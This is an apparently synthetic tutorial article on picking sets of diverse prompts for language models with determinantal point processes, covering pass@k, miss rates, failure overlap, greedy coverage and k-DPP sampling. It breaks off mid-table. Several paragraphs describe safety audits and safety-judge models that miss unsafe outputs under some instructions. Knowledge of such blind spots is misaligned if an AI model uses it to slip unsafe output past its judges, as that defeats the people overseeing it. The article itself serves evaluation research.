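# Selecting diverse prompts with determinantal point processes for more reliable language models

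## Prompts, sampling budgets and two measures of reliability

A large language model, which generates a continuation of a given text, may answer a question correctly under one instruction and incorrectly under another. Several attempts under different instructions will therefore often include a correct answer even when a single attempt fails. Each attempt takes computing time, so someone has to choose which instructions to use, and the common practice is to take those with the best average scores. Another way is to use a determinantal point process (DPP), a probability distribution that favours sets whose members are both good and unlike one another. Whether this is better depends on whether the goal is to get at least one correct answer or at least one warning when an output is unsafe.

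### One question and a pool of instructions

Suppose a model is asked how many ways there are to climb ten stairs, taking one or two at a time. The answer is 89. An instruction prompt (a "prompt" from here on) is text given to the model with the question, describing how to approach it. "Work backwards" suits this question well because the last move started from the ninth stair or the eighth, so the count for ten stairs is the count for nine plus the count for eight. "Check small cases" works too, since the counts for one to five stairs are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the pattern is not hard to spot. "Write equations first" is riskier. With *a* single steps and *b* double steps, the equation *a* + 2*b* = 10 has six solutions, and a model that doesn't count different orders of steps separately will answer 6. For a question about people's ages in nine years' time, writing equations first would probably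 work best, and checking small cases would help little.

The candidate pool is the list of n prompts from which someone selects a set. A language model can write these prompts. In *Dipper*, Hu, Lau and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o seven sample instructions, including "Answer this question as a scientist would", and had it write 200 more. The sampling budget, k, is the maximum number of answers to generate for each question. Even with k = 5, a pool of 200 prompts contains about 2.5 billion possible sets of five, too many to try.

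Top-scoring selection avoids the search. It scores each prompt on some development questions, which have known answers and aren't used in the final test, and takes the k prompts with the highest averages. Hu and colleagues used only 20 development questions for each task, so each question changes a prompt's score by five percentage points. For a prompt that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 11 points, so some of the order at the top of the ranking is bound to be luck.

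One prompt can also give different answers each time it is run. A model writes by drawing words or parts of words one at a time from a probability distribution, and the sampling temperature sets how widely that distribution spreads. Answers vary more as the temperature rises, while near zero the model almost always picks the most likely option. Researchers compare prompts by meaning rather than wording using embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that a separate model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.

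### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model given a single prompt answers a question correctly with probability p, and the k answers are independent, then pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Because p is unknown, one estimates pass@k by generating N ≥ k answers and counting the number c that are correct.

Putting c/N in place of p looks natural but gives a biased result. The quantity (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so random errors in the estimate of p push its average up and push the estimated pass@k down. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, popularised a better estimator. Imagine picking k of the N answers at random. There are C(N, k) ways to do it, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and C(N − c, k) of them contain no correct answer. So

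pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

averaged over all the questions in the test. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, there are 120 possible picks, of which 56 contain no correct answer, and the estimate is 0.53. The naive formula gives 0.49. Chen and colleagues generated 200 answers per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

This estimator assumes that all N answers are independent draws for the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out in a critique of its misuse. A set of k different prompts breaks the assumption, because each prompt has its own probability of success. If prompt i solves the question with probability p_i, and each prompt gets one attempt, then

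pass@k = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i),

where ∏ stands for the product over the k prompts. Say "work backwards" solves the stairs question with probability 0.6, "check small cases" with 0.5 and "write equations first" with 0.1. All three fail with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18, so pass@3 is 0.82.

Pooling the answers from different prompts and applying the one-prompt formula would be a mistake, because the result is never too high on average and can be much too low, which would hide the gain a mixed set is meant to bring. If one prompt solves a question 90% of the time and another never does, their average is 45%, and the one-prompt formula gives 1 − 0.55², or about 0.70. Asking each prompt once actually succeeds 90% of the time. As long as each prompt appears only once, observed success rates can go straight into the product form without bias, because the expected value of a product of independent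 estimates is the product of their expected values.

Both formulas apply to one question at a time, and their average over many questions can behave quite differently from the average score. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) notes that on a dataset of many problems, models' results can diverge as k grows. As an extreme example, suppose one prompt solves every question half the time, while another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Both score 50%, but with ten attempts per question, the first prompt solves about 99.9% of questions at least once, while the second still solves only 50%. For a set of different prompts, the average also depends on failure overlap, which is how much the prompts tend to fail on the same questions.

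Raising the temperature is the easiest way to get more varied answers. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. They attributed the difference to the greater diversity of answers at higher temperatures, since pass@k counts a set as successful if it contains one correct answer, however bad the others are. Raising the temperature is therefore a baseline for any method of choosing diverse prompts.

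### Checkers and majority votes

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score one would get if an oracle picked the best of the k answers. Without some way to pick that answer, pass@k is a poor guide to what a user receives. Suppose five attempts at the stairs question give 6, 6, 89, 6 and 55. The question counts as solved under pass@5 because one of them is correct, but a user who does not already know the answer cannot tell which one. Majority voting, the usual fallback, picks the most common answer, which here is 6.

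Repeated sampling suits programming and formal mathematics, because unit tests or a proof checker can identify a correct answer automatically. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) report that a coding model solved 15.9% of the real software issues in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one attempt and 56% with 250, and the tests could identify the successes. On 128 ordinary mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct (the share of problems that at least one answer gets right) rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. But over the same range, the largest improvement from choosing answers by majority vote or with a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A correct answer that appears once in a hundred attempts adds to coverage but does not change which answer is most common.

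Those models are from 2024, but the gap has not closed for small models since. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports substantial gaps between pass@16 and majority voting for Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B. On one set of 441 problems, a method for choosing the final answer closed only 12.54% of the gap between majority voting and full coverage.

Checkers make mistakes too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 problems they examined had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. On multiple-choice questions with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, so a high pass@10 may be almost no evidence of ability.

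A prompt that succeeds where the others fail can therefore raise pass@k a lot even when its correct answer is outvoted. Hu and colleagues judged their prompt sets mostly by majority voting, and their accuracy figures are not pass@k figures.

### The miss rate

In safety work, the worry is that every attempt will overlook a real problem. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that none of the k prompts reveals or flags. It applies in two settings, where the prompts serve different purposes.

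In an audit, the auditor gives the model under test one risky request under k different prompts to see whether it ever answers unsafely. If prompt i draws out an unsafe answer with probability p_i, the chance that every answer is safe is ∏(1 − p_i), the same product as before. When these probabilities are small, the audit will often miss the unsafe behavior. If the model answers a request unsafely one time in fifty under a single prompt, five draws will all be safe about 90% of the time, and even 150 draws will all be safe about 5% of the time.

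Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured this on 5,694 test requests from the safety benchmark AIRBench. They collected five answers per request from Qwen 2.5 7B, then 150 per request in a separate round. The overall share of unsafe answers was nearly the same in both rounds, at 7.50% and 7.54%. But the number of requests with at least one unsafe answer roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554, and 790 of those 1,554 had produced no unsafe answers in the first round. If the 150-answer round is treated as the truth, five answers missed 51% of the requests that could go wrong. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the same calculation gives 74% (214 of 290).

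These figures come from repeating an unchanged request, so they do not show how much changing the instruction would have caught. They may also be somewhat high, because false alarms from the automatic judge accumulate across the 150 answers to each request. When one of the two researchers scored 200 answers by hand, about a fifth of those the judge had labelled unsafe were safe.

The miss rate is also stricter than some other safety measures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label over 20 answers and finds 92.5% agreement, which reaches 95% with three or more answers. The majority label counts a request as safe even if three of the 20 answers are unsafe, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model *ever* answers unsafely would count that request as unsafe.

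In the other setting, the prompts go to a safety judge, a language model that reads an output and labels it harmful or safe. The judge classifies the same output under each of k instructions, and a miss occurs when it labels a harmful output safe under all k. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge instructions with the same definition of harm. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4-6, used each of them to classify the answers of six models, including itself, to 400 risky requests. For DeepSeek V3, the measured share of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instruction. Rewording an instruction without changing its structure or framing shifted measured harmful shares by up to 20.1 percentage points. The judge ran at temperature zero, where repeating one instruction should give much the same verdict each time, so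 nearly all the variety has to come from the wording.

Without human labels, Zhang could not tell whether the stricter instructions caught harmful answers that the others missed, or wrongly flagged harmless ones. Because the instructions disagree, a well-chosen set could lower the miss rate, but the disagreement does not measure the miss rate of any instruction.

A miss rate is also hard to interpret without the matching false-positive rate, because flagging everything lowers it. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of 21 automatic judges in use at the education company MagicSchool, warns that when real failures are rare, false alarms outnumber them even at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, 100,000 harmless outputs produce 1,000 false alarms. Five such instructions with independent errors would produce about 4,900 if any one of them could flag an output. MagicSchool's panels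 instead stop at the first passing verdict, which keeps costs down but lets one lenient judge clear an output.

### Generating answers and checking them

So far, the budget k has covered both writing an answer and checking it. A selection method may reduce the work needed for one but not the other.

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, generate a large batch of N answers to a question, use the model's internal activations to pick k that differ, and send only those k to the checker. They note that this needs fewer checks but no less computation than ordinary sampling, because the model must generate all N answers before the filter can run. This is worthwhile when checking is expensive. In a test on protein sequences, where a real check would require laboratory work, they generated 2,048 candidates at each sequence length and used computed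 plausibility scores instead. Random selection needed 240.3 checks on average to find a plausible sequence, and their filter needed 6.7.

Selecting prompts before generation reduces both the number of answers generated and the number checked. With a pool of 200 prompts, a budget of five and 1,000 questions, running every prompt on every question and then filtering means generating 200,000 answers to check 5,000. Choosing five prompts beforehand means generating and checking only 5,000. Scoring the 200 prompts on 20 development questions takes another 4,000 answers, each checked against a known solution, but this is done only once. The sampler in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) falls between these two approaches because it drops redundant answers before they are finished, which saves part of the computation needed to generate them.

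The balance shifts a little in the safety settings. An auditor who generates k answers must also have each one judged. When the model is itself a safety judge, the k generated outputs are verdicts, and the expensive check is human review of the flags.

Selecting prompts in advance has its own disadvantage, because the answers aren't available yet. A filter can compare finished answers and detect that two are nearly the same, but someone selecting prompts in advance has to guess which ones will fail together from only the prompts, their past scores and perhaps the question.

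## Why the best individual prompts can make a poor set

Top-scoring selection ranks prompts one at a time, so it doesn't account for whether the selected prompts fail on the same questions. Two prompts with high average scores may fail together so often that the second adds almost nothing. A mediocre prompt may be a better addition if it solves most of the questions that a good one misses. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they ran several versions of a program side by side and hoped that the versions would not all fail at once, and the equation they derived also applies to prompts.

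### Failure overlap

Let f_i be the probability that prompt i fails on a particular question, which is 1 − p_i in the notation for pass@k. It varies from question to question. If a model answers one question under prompt 1 and then, in a separate run, under prompt 2, both answers are wrong with probability f_1 f_2. With E standing for the average over questions, the pair fails at the rate

E[f_1 f_2] = E[f_1] E[f_2] + Cov(f_1, f_2).

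The covariance on the right is the failure overlap. It is by definition the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so the equation always holds. It is positive when questions that are hard for one prompt tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. Pass@2 is 1 minus the left-hand side. For the miss rate, f_i is the chance that prompt i misses an unsafe case, and the average is over unsafe cases.

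The two runs are independent once the question is fixed, but their overlap can still be positive because both prompts face the same question. Suppose someone draws a question at random and learns only that prompt 1 failed on it. The question is then more likely to be hard, so prompt 2 is more likely to fail too.

When a single prompt runs twice, the covariance becomes the variance of f, which cannot be negative. Repeating a prompt therefore does worse than the naive calculation E[f]² suggests, unless every question is equally hard for it. In *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini credit this result to Eckhardt and Lee, who derived it in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Littlewood and Miller then extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* by letting the teams use different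 methods, which replaces the variance with a covariance that can be negative.

Suppose half the questions are counting puzzles like the one about the stairs and half are puzzles about people's ages. Prompt A succeeds with probability 0.9 on counting puzzles and 0.3 on age puzzles. The corresponding probabilities are 0.88 and 0.3 for prompt B, and 0.2 and 0.8 for prompt C. Their averages are 0.60, 0.59 and 0.50, so selecting the top-scoring prompts with k = 2 gives A and B.

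| Pair | E[f_1] E[f_2] | Failure overlap | Both fail | Pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A used twice | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| A with B | 0.164 | 0.087 | 0.251 | 0.749 |
| A with C | 0.200 | −0.090 | 0.110 | 0.890 |

B is almost a copy of A, and using both does slightly worse than using A twice. C has the lowest average, but pairing A with C raises pass@2 to 0.89 because C does well on the age puzzles. When A fails on a random question, that question is an age puzzle seven times out of eight. A second attempt with A then fails 62.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for an attempt with C.

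Real overlaps are more often positive than negative, at least between programs. In an experiment described in the review by Littlewood and colleagues, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern for coding agents, with 429 coincident failures compared with about 115 expected under independence.

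Redundancy can help even when there is positive overlap. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, systems that combined three versions and needed two to be right were on average ten times as reliable as single versions. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models write programs for three specifications in four programming languages. They found that pairing programs could improve reliability, by an amount that depended on the specification, the language and the generation settings. Prompts given to one model may well overlap more than these programs do, because the same gaps in the model's knowledge affect every prompt.

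### When a mixed pair wins

Mixing two prompts has a limited downside. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that

E[f_1 f_2] ≤ √(E[f_1²] E[f_2²]).

E[f_1²] is the rate at which prompt 1 fails twice in a row, and E[f_2²] is the same for prompt 2. The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the two rates, so it lies between them. A pair of different prompts therefore never fails more often than the worse prompt used twice.

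A pair of prompts with different patterns of failure can still do worse than the better prompt used twice. For example, a weak prompt W might succeed with probability 0.3 on counting and 0.35 on ages. Its overlap with A is slightly negative (−0.0075), which helps, but A with W fails on 26.25% of questions, while A used twice fails on 25%. W fails so often on both kinds of question that its different pattern of failures cannot make up for it.

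Expanding the square (f_1 − f_2)² shows exactly where the line falls:

E[f_1 f_2] = ½ (E[f_1²] + E[f_2²]) − ½ E[(f_1 − f_2)²].

The last average measures how differently the two prompts fail. If prompt 1 is the better one to repeat, the mixed pair beats repeating it only when E[(f_1 − f_2)²] is larger than E[f_2²] − E[f_1²], the extra failures from repeating prompt 2 instead of prompt 1. For A and C, the difference measure is 0.37 and the extra failures are 0.09, so C is well worth pairing with A. For A and W, the figures are 0.18 and 0.21, so repeating A is better. A method for choosing prompts therefore has to weigh quality against difference, since enough of either can make up for a lack of the other.

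*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) defines diversity by this same squared difference and analyses data from students who checked two simulated railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 ran tests. For each method, f is the share of students who missed a given fault. In one program, two readers would both miss 25.3% of the faults on average and two testers 32.9%, but a reader and a tester would both miss only 17.9%. The overlap between reading and testing in that program was negative, at −0.038. In the other program it was slightly positive, at 0.004, but a mixed pair would still miss fewer faults, 19.9% against 23.5% for two readers and 28.2% for two testers. For a mixed pair to do better, the overlap only has to be lower than it would be for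 a repeat. These figures are calculated from individual miss rates, because nobody worked in pairs. Squaring an estimated share slightly inflates the figures for two readers or two testers, here by less than a percentage point.

With three or more prompts, pairwise overlaps don't determine how well the set performs. Suppose there are four equally common types of question, and each prompt always fails on two types and always solves the other two. One prompt fails on types 1 and 2, and another on types 1 and 3. A third prompt has zero overlap with each of them whether it fails on types 1 and 4 or on types 2 and 3. In the first case, all three prompts fail on type 1, so pass@3 is 75%. In the second, each type has at least one prompt that solves it, so pass@3 is 100%. A method that uses only averages and pairwise overlaps can't tell these two sets apart.

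### Coverage and greedy selection

Coverage is the share of questions that at least one prompt in a set solves, so it measures the set as a whole. It can be calculated from a success table, which has a row for each prompt, a column for each development question, and a mark wherever the prompt solved the question.

Coverage is a submodular function, which means that it has diminishing returns. If S is a subset of T, and x is a prompt outside T, then

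coverage(S ∪ {x}) − coverage(S) ≥ coverage(T ∪ {x}) − coverage(T).

The gain from adding x is the share of questions that x solves and the current set does not, and a larger set leaves fewer such questions. Gains in average pass@k also shrink when the table holds probabilities instead of marks. On each question, a new prompt adds its success probability times the probability that all the others fail, which can only fall as the set grows.

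Greedy selection starts with the prompt that solves the most questions, then repeatedly adds the prompt that solves the most of those remaining until it has k prompts. Choosing five prompts from a pool of 200 this way takes about 1,000 comparisons, while checking every possible set of five would take 2.5 billion. Greedy selection needs no more model answers than top-scoring selection, because both use the same table.

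Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set. Suppose we add a prompt D to A, B and C, and D succeeds with probability 0.95 on counting and 0.15 on ages. Greedy selection takes A, which has the highest average, and then C, for a pass@2 of 0.89. The best pair is C and D, at 0.895, although both have lower averages than A and B. Littlewood and colleagues warn that in software, too, two individually inferior methods can make the best pair.

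The shortfall is limited, though, because greedy selection always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Suppose the best set of k prompts has coverage OPT. At any step, adding all k of those prompts would close the gap between the current coverage and OPT, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of it. Greedy selection adds a prompt that does at least as well, so after k steps the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of OPT, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. For k = 5, greedy selection reaches at least 67% of OPT. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% for every coverage problem and every k unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In practice, greedy sets usually come much closer to the best coverage than this minimum.

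### Tests on retrievers and on model–prompt pairs

In *Retriever Portfolios*, Stouras, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) compared greedy selection with taking the top performers when choosing retrievers, programs that fetch passages from a document collection for a language model to read along with a question. Their pool held 360 retrievers, many of them the same program with different settings. They scored each retriever by the share of relevant documents it found for training questions from four question-answering benchmarks. They then picked sets of up to five retrievers and tested them on new questions, counting the best result within the set for each question.

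The best single retriever found 49.1% of the relevant documents. The five with the highest average scores together found 49.2%, so the other four added almost nothing. They were mostly close variants of the first. The five picked by greedy selection found 59.4%, though the fourth one picked had an average training score of only 0.50, against 0.61 for the first. Fetching more passages didn't explain the gain, since two complementary retrievers beat the best single retriever even when the single one returned 20 passages.

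This is the clearest evidence for choosing complementary sets, but it depends on counting the best result for each question. In practice, a trained router had to predict which members of a set to use. When the router ran three retrievers from a set of four and Gemma-3-27B wrote the answers, average exact-match accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 42.4% for the best single retriever. Stouras and colleagues made their comparison with the top five using document recall, not answer accuracy.

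Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, selected pairs of models and prompts rather than prompts alone. They combined eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, with five prompts each, for a total of 40 pairs. Five chosen pairs answer a question, and another model, the summarizer, reads their answers and gives a final one. The researchers chose the five pairs using 400 questions with known answers, then tested the resulting system on the rest of three multiple-choice datasets: AIME (competition mathematics), CLadder (causal reasoning) and MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge).

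The accuracy-seeking rule took the five most accurate pairs. The diversity-seeking rule began with the most accurate pair and kept adding whichever pair disagreed most with those already chosen, provided its accuracy was at least 40%. The complementary rule added pairs according to how much they improved the summarizer's accuracy. To save computation, it picked a model first and then one of that model's prompts. In each table cell, the first number comes from the full pool and the second from a pool without the strongest model.

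| Rule | AIME | CLadder | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-seeking | 0.377 / 0.364 | 0.777 / 0.780 | 0.746 / 0.666 |
| Diversity-seeking | 0.483 / 0.468 | 0.742 / 0.765 | 0.683 / 0.669 |
| Complementary | 0.654 / 0.632 | 0.812 / 0.802 | 0.738 / 0.711 |
| All 40 pairs (35 in the smaller pool) | 0.658 / 0.621 | 0.801 / 0.790 | 0.724 / 0.687 |

Seeking disagreement helped a lot on AIME but hurt on CLadder, and it lowered accuracy by more than six percentage points on MMLU-Pro with the full pool. Disagreement between two pairs can mean that each solves what the other misses, or that one of them is often wrong. The complementary rule beat the accuracy-seeking rule in five of the six settings, but it required 16,000 calls to the summarizer. A greedy rule that needed no summarizer calls scored each set by how well its answers predicted the correct one. It beat the accuracy-seeking rule on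 AIME and MMLU-Pro but lost to it on CLadder.

The summarizer has to give one answer, so these accuracies are not pass@5. Adding a weak model–prompt pair can lead it to a wrong answer and lower its accuracy, whereas adding a prompt never lowers coverage. The 1 − 1/e guarantee therefore doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues also found that one model's answers under different prompts are more alike than different models' answers under the same prompt. Much of the gain may come from mixing models, and a set of instructions for a single model offers less variety.

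### Small tables and new questions

Greedy selection depends on the accuracy of its table. Suppose each of 200 prompts has a 60% chance of solving any question, and each gets one attempt at 20 development questions. The best prompt will probably solve 17 or 18 of them by luck. Dozens of others will happen to solve the two or three it missed, so greedy selection will reach full coverage on the table with two prompts, although their true pass@2 is 84%. Because every question is then covered, the table can't help choose the other three prompts.

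More questions help, but the number can be large. Stouras and colleagues prove that, when choosing k prompts from a pool of n, a sample of questions proportional to k log n is enough for the table's coverage to be close to the true coverage for every possible set at once. For five prompts from a pool of 200, the standard calculation behind their result gives about 1,270 questions for a 95% chance that every set's coverage in the table is within ten percentage points of the truth. Filling that table would take about 254,000 answers. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer questions will often be enough, but Hu and colleagues had only 20 for each task.

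Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, study a related problem in which a selector picks one algorithm from a set for each new input. They prove that with a large enough set, overfitting (doing much better on the training data than on new inputs) is unavoidable in the worst case, however simple the selector. In their experiments on integer programming, results on the training data kept improving as the set grew, while results on new inputs eventually got worse. When every prompt in a set runs on every question, adding a prompt can't reduce coverage, because it never removes a correct answer. But the set's coverage on the table can still be much higher than its coverage on new questions.

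Even a large table describes only the mix of questions that went into it. When counting and age puzzles are equally common, C is a far better partner for A than a second run of A. If nine questions in ten are counting puzzles, A used twice has a pass@2 of 0.942, while A with C has only 0.914. The second run of A becomes the better choice once counting puzzles make up more than five-sixths of the questions. The table also has no results for a new question, even a counting puzzle much like ten others in the table, or for a new prompt, even one that merely rewords an old one.

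A DPP's kernel, a matrix of each prompt's quality and each pair's similarity, can fill these gaps. One can compute the similarities from the texts of the prompts, or of the prompts and the question together, without running every prompt on every question. One can then use results from similar questions for a new one, and identify two paraphrases as near duplicates before either has produced an answer. This works only if prompts with similar vectors also tend to fail on the same questions, an assumption that a success table doesn't need.

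## How a determinantal point process scores and selects a set

A determinantal point process starts from a kernel, L, and gives every possible set of prompts a probability. The kernel is a table with one row and one column for each of the n prompts in the pool. The diagonal entry L_ii is larger for better prompts, and the entry L_ij is larger when prompts i and j are both good and alike. For a set S, let L_S be the smaller table that keeps only the rows and columns of the prompts in S. The DPP draws S with probability

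P(S) = det(L_S) / det(L + I),

where det stands for the determinant, a number computed from a square table, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A DPP in this form is an L-ensemble. The denominator makes the probabilities of all 2^n sets, including the empty one, add up to 1. With two prompts it's easy to check, because

(L_11 + 1)(L_22 + 1) − L_12² = 1 + L_11 + L_22 + (L_11 L_22 − L_12²),

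and the terms on the right are the determinants for the empty set, prompt 1 alone, prompt 2 alone, and both together.

Odile Macchi introduced these distributions in 1975 to describe fermions, particles such as electrons that never occupy the same state. She called them "fermion processes" (*Faster Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes*, 2017). *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) presented the theory to machine learning researchers and applied it to tasks such as finding varied search results and summarising documents. Two paraphrased prompts are like two electrons in nearly the same state, so the DPP rarely selects both.

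### The determinant as a squared volume

The kernel must be positive semidefinite, so we can assign each prompt i a vector b_i such that L_ij is the dot product of b_i and b_j. The determinant of L_S is the squared volume of the slanted box (a parallelepiped) whose edges are the vectors of the prompts in S, so it is never negative.

For one prompt, the volume is the length of its vector. For two, the box is a parallelogram, and its area is the length of one vector times the distance from the tip of the other to the line through the first. Adding a third vector multiplies that area by the distance from its tip to the plane of the first two, and so on. Two long vectors that point in nearly the same direction enclose little area. A set has a large determinant only if its vectors are long and each points well away from the space the others span.

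The average distance between pairs is a simpler measure of diversity, but a set made of a few tight clusters can score highly on it. For example, suppose four unit vectors form two clusters of two, with a dot product of 0.95 within each cluster and 0 between clusters. If distance is 1 minus the dot product, their average distance is 0.68. Four unit vectors whose dot products are all 0.35 have a slightly lower average distance, 0.65, although no two of them are close. But the squared volume is 0.56 for this second set and only 0.0095 for the clustered one.

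Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, saw the same effect when they trained a language model to vary its responses. They asked the model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. Two cities dominated the answers when training used average pairwise distance to measure diversity, while training with the determinant led to a wider range of cities. They studied responses rather than prompts, but the geometry is the same for any set of vectors.

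### Quality and similarity

A convenient way to build the kernel is to write each entry as

L_ij = q_i s_ij q_j,

where q_i is the quality of prompt i, which one might estimate from its past scores, and s_ij is the similarity of prompts i and j, which one might compute from embeddings. Every prompt has similarity 1 to itself, so L_ii = q_i². In the geometric picture, q_i is the length of the vector b_i, and s_ij is the cosine of the angle between b_i and b_j. For two prompts with similarity s,

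det(L_S) = q_1² q_2² − (q_1 s q_2)² = q_1² q_2² (1 − s²).

For a larger set, the determinant is the product of all the squared qualities times the determinant of the similarities alone.

Because this formula squares both quality and similarity, doubling one prompt's quality quadruples the determinant of every set that contains it. A similarity of 0.5 lowers a pair's determinant by only 25%, while 0.95 lowers it by 90%. A DPP therefore strongly penalizes near-copies but treats somewhat related prompts much like unrelated ones.

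The determinant 1 − s² is the same for similarities s and −s, so it is zero for two vectors that point in exactly opposite directions, just as it is for identical vectors. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017), in *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, suggest replacing s with (1 + s)/2, which keeps the kernel positive semidefinite and puts every similarity between 0 and 1. This also raises every similarity below 1. For example, 0.2 becomes 0.6.

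### Sets of exactly k prompts

An L-ensemble draws sets of any size, which is awkward when the sampling budget is fixed. Prompts A, B and C from the earlier example had average success rates of 0.60, 0.59 and 0.50. Suppose these are their qualities, A and B have a similarity of 0.95, and C has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The L-ensemble draws the empty set 47% of the time, a single prompt 45% of the time, and a pair 8.5% of the time. A appears in 21.5% of draws and B in 20.8%, so they would appear together in about 4.5% if they were independent. They appear together in 0.7%, which is what people mean when they say that a DPP makes similar items repel each other.

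A k-DPP solves the problem of size by keeping only the sets with k members:

P_k(S) = det(L_S) / (the sum of det(L_T) over all sets T of size k).

For k = 2, there are three possible pairs of prompts. The last column repeats the pass@2 calculation for the two kinds of puzzle.

| Pair | q_1² q_2² | 1 − s² | Determinant | Probability | Pass@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.1253 | 0.0975 | 0.0122 | 6.7% | 0.749 |
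| A with C | 0.0900 | 0.9600 | 0.0864 | 47.4% | 0.890 |
| B with C | 0.0870 | 0.9600 | 0.0835 | 45.9% | 0.882 |

A and B, the two prompts with the highest scores, now form the least likely pair. C has the lowest average but is in the set 93% of the time. A and B are nearly interchangeable and have almost the same quality, so the 2-DPP pairs C with B almost as often as with A, even though A is the best single prompt. In this example, the choice between them makes little difference, since the pass@2 of B with C is only 0.008 below that of A with C.

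Qualities affect a k-DPP only through their ratios, because multiplying every entry of the kernel by the same number multiplies the determinant of every set of size k by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized. For an L-ensemble, the same multiplication changes the expected size of the set. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Fixed-size and Varying-size Determinantal Point Processes* (2018) shows that, for large sets, a k-DPP and an L-ensemble with a matching expected size are largely interchangeable in practice. In our example of only three prompts, multiplying the kernel for A, B and C by about 19 makes the L-ensemble draw two prompts on average, but only 63% of its draws contain exactly two, and 19% contain all three and exceed the budget.

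The probabilities in the table depend on the size of the quality differences in the kernel. A with B would become more likely than A with C only if C's quality fell from 0.50 to below 0.19. The kernel therefore gives too much probability to sets with weak prompts. The weak prompt W from the earlier example has an average of 0.325. If its similarity to A is also 0.2, the determinant for A with W is 0.0365, three times that for A with B, even though A with W has a slightly lower pass@2.

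Chen, Zhang and Zhou, who were recommending films and songs, dealt with this by adding a setting θ between 0 and 1. If r_i is the score of item i, they replace the logarithm of the determinant with

θ × (the sum of r_i) + (1 − θ) × log det(s_S),

where s_S holds the similarities within S. This is the same as using a DPP with quality q_i = exp(α r_i), where α = θ / (2(1 − θ)). At θ = 1, only the scores count, and the method becomes top-scoring selection. On a dataset of Netflix ratings, Chen, Zhang and Zhou found that the ranking of films users had actually liked was best at about θ = 0.7, so some diversity improved even the accuracy of the recommendations. With the average success rates of A, B, C and W as scores, any θ between about 0.90 and 0.96 puts A with C first, A with B second and A with W third, which is the correct order for pass@2. The right setting depends on the scale of the scores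 and on how well similarity predicts shared failures, so a value that suits films may be a poor one for prompts.

### Drawing a set exactly

Drawing five prompts from a pool of 200 with a k-DPP would take 2.5 billion determinants if one computed the determinant of every set of size k. The standard method needs far fewer calculations. *DPPy* (2018), which describes a Python package for drawing from DPPs, traces this method to a 2006 theorem that any DPP is a mixture of simpler ones. Zou and Marzouk (2026) give the version for a k-DPP in *Data Curation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials by Determinantal Point Processes*, where they use it to pick arrangements of atoms for computationally demanding quantum calculations.

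The method first finds the eigenvectors of L. L scales each eigenvector by a factor λ, its eigenvalue, without turning it. For n prompts, L has n eigenvectors, each with one number per prompt. They have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Here are the eigenvectors for A, B and C.

| Eigenvalue | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.706 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 0.234 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.98 |
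| 0.018 | 0.70 | −0.71 | 0.00 |

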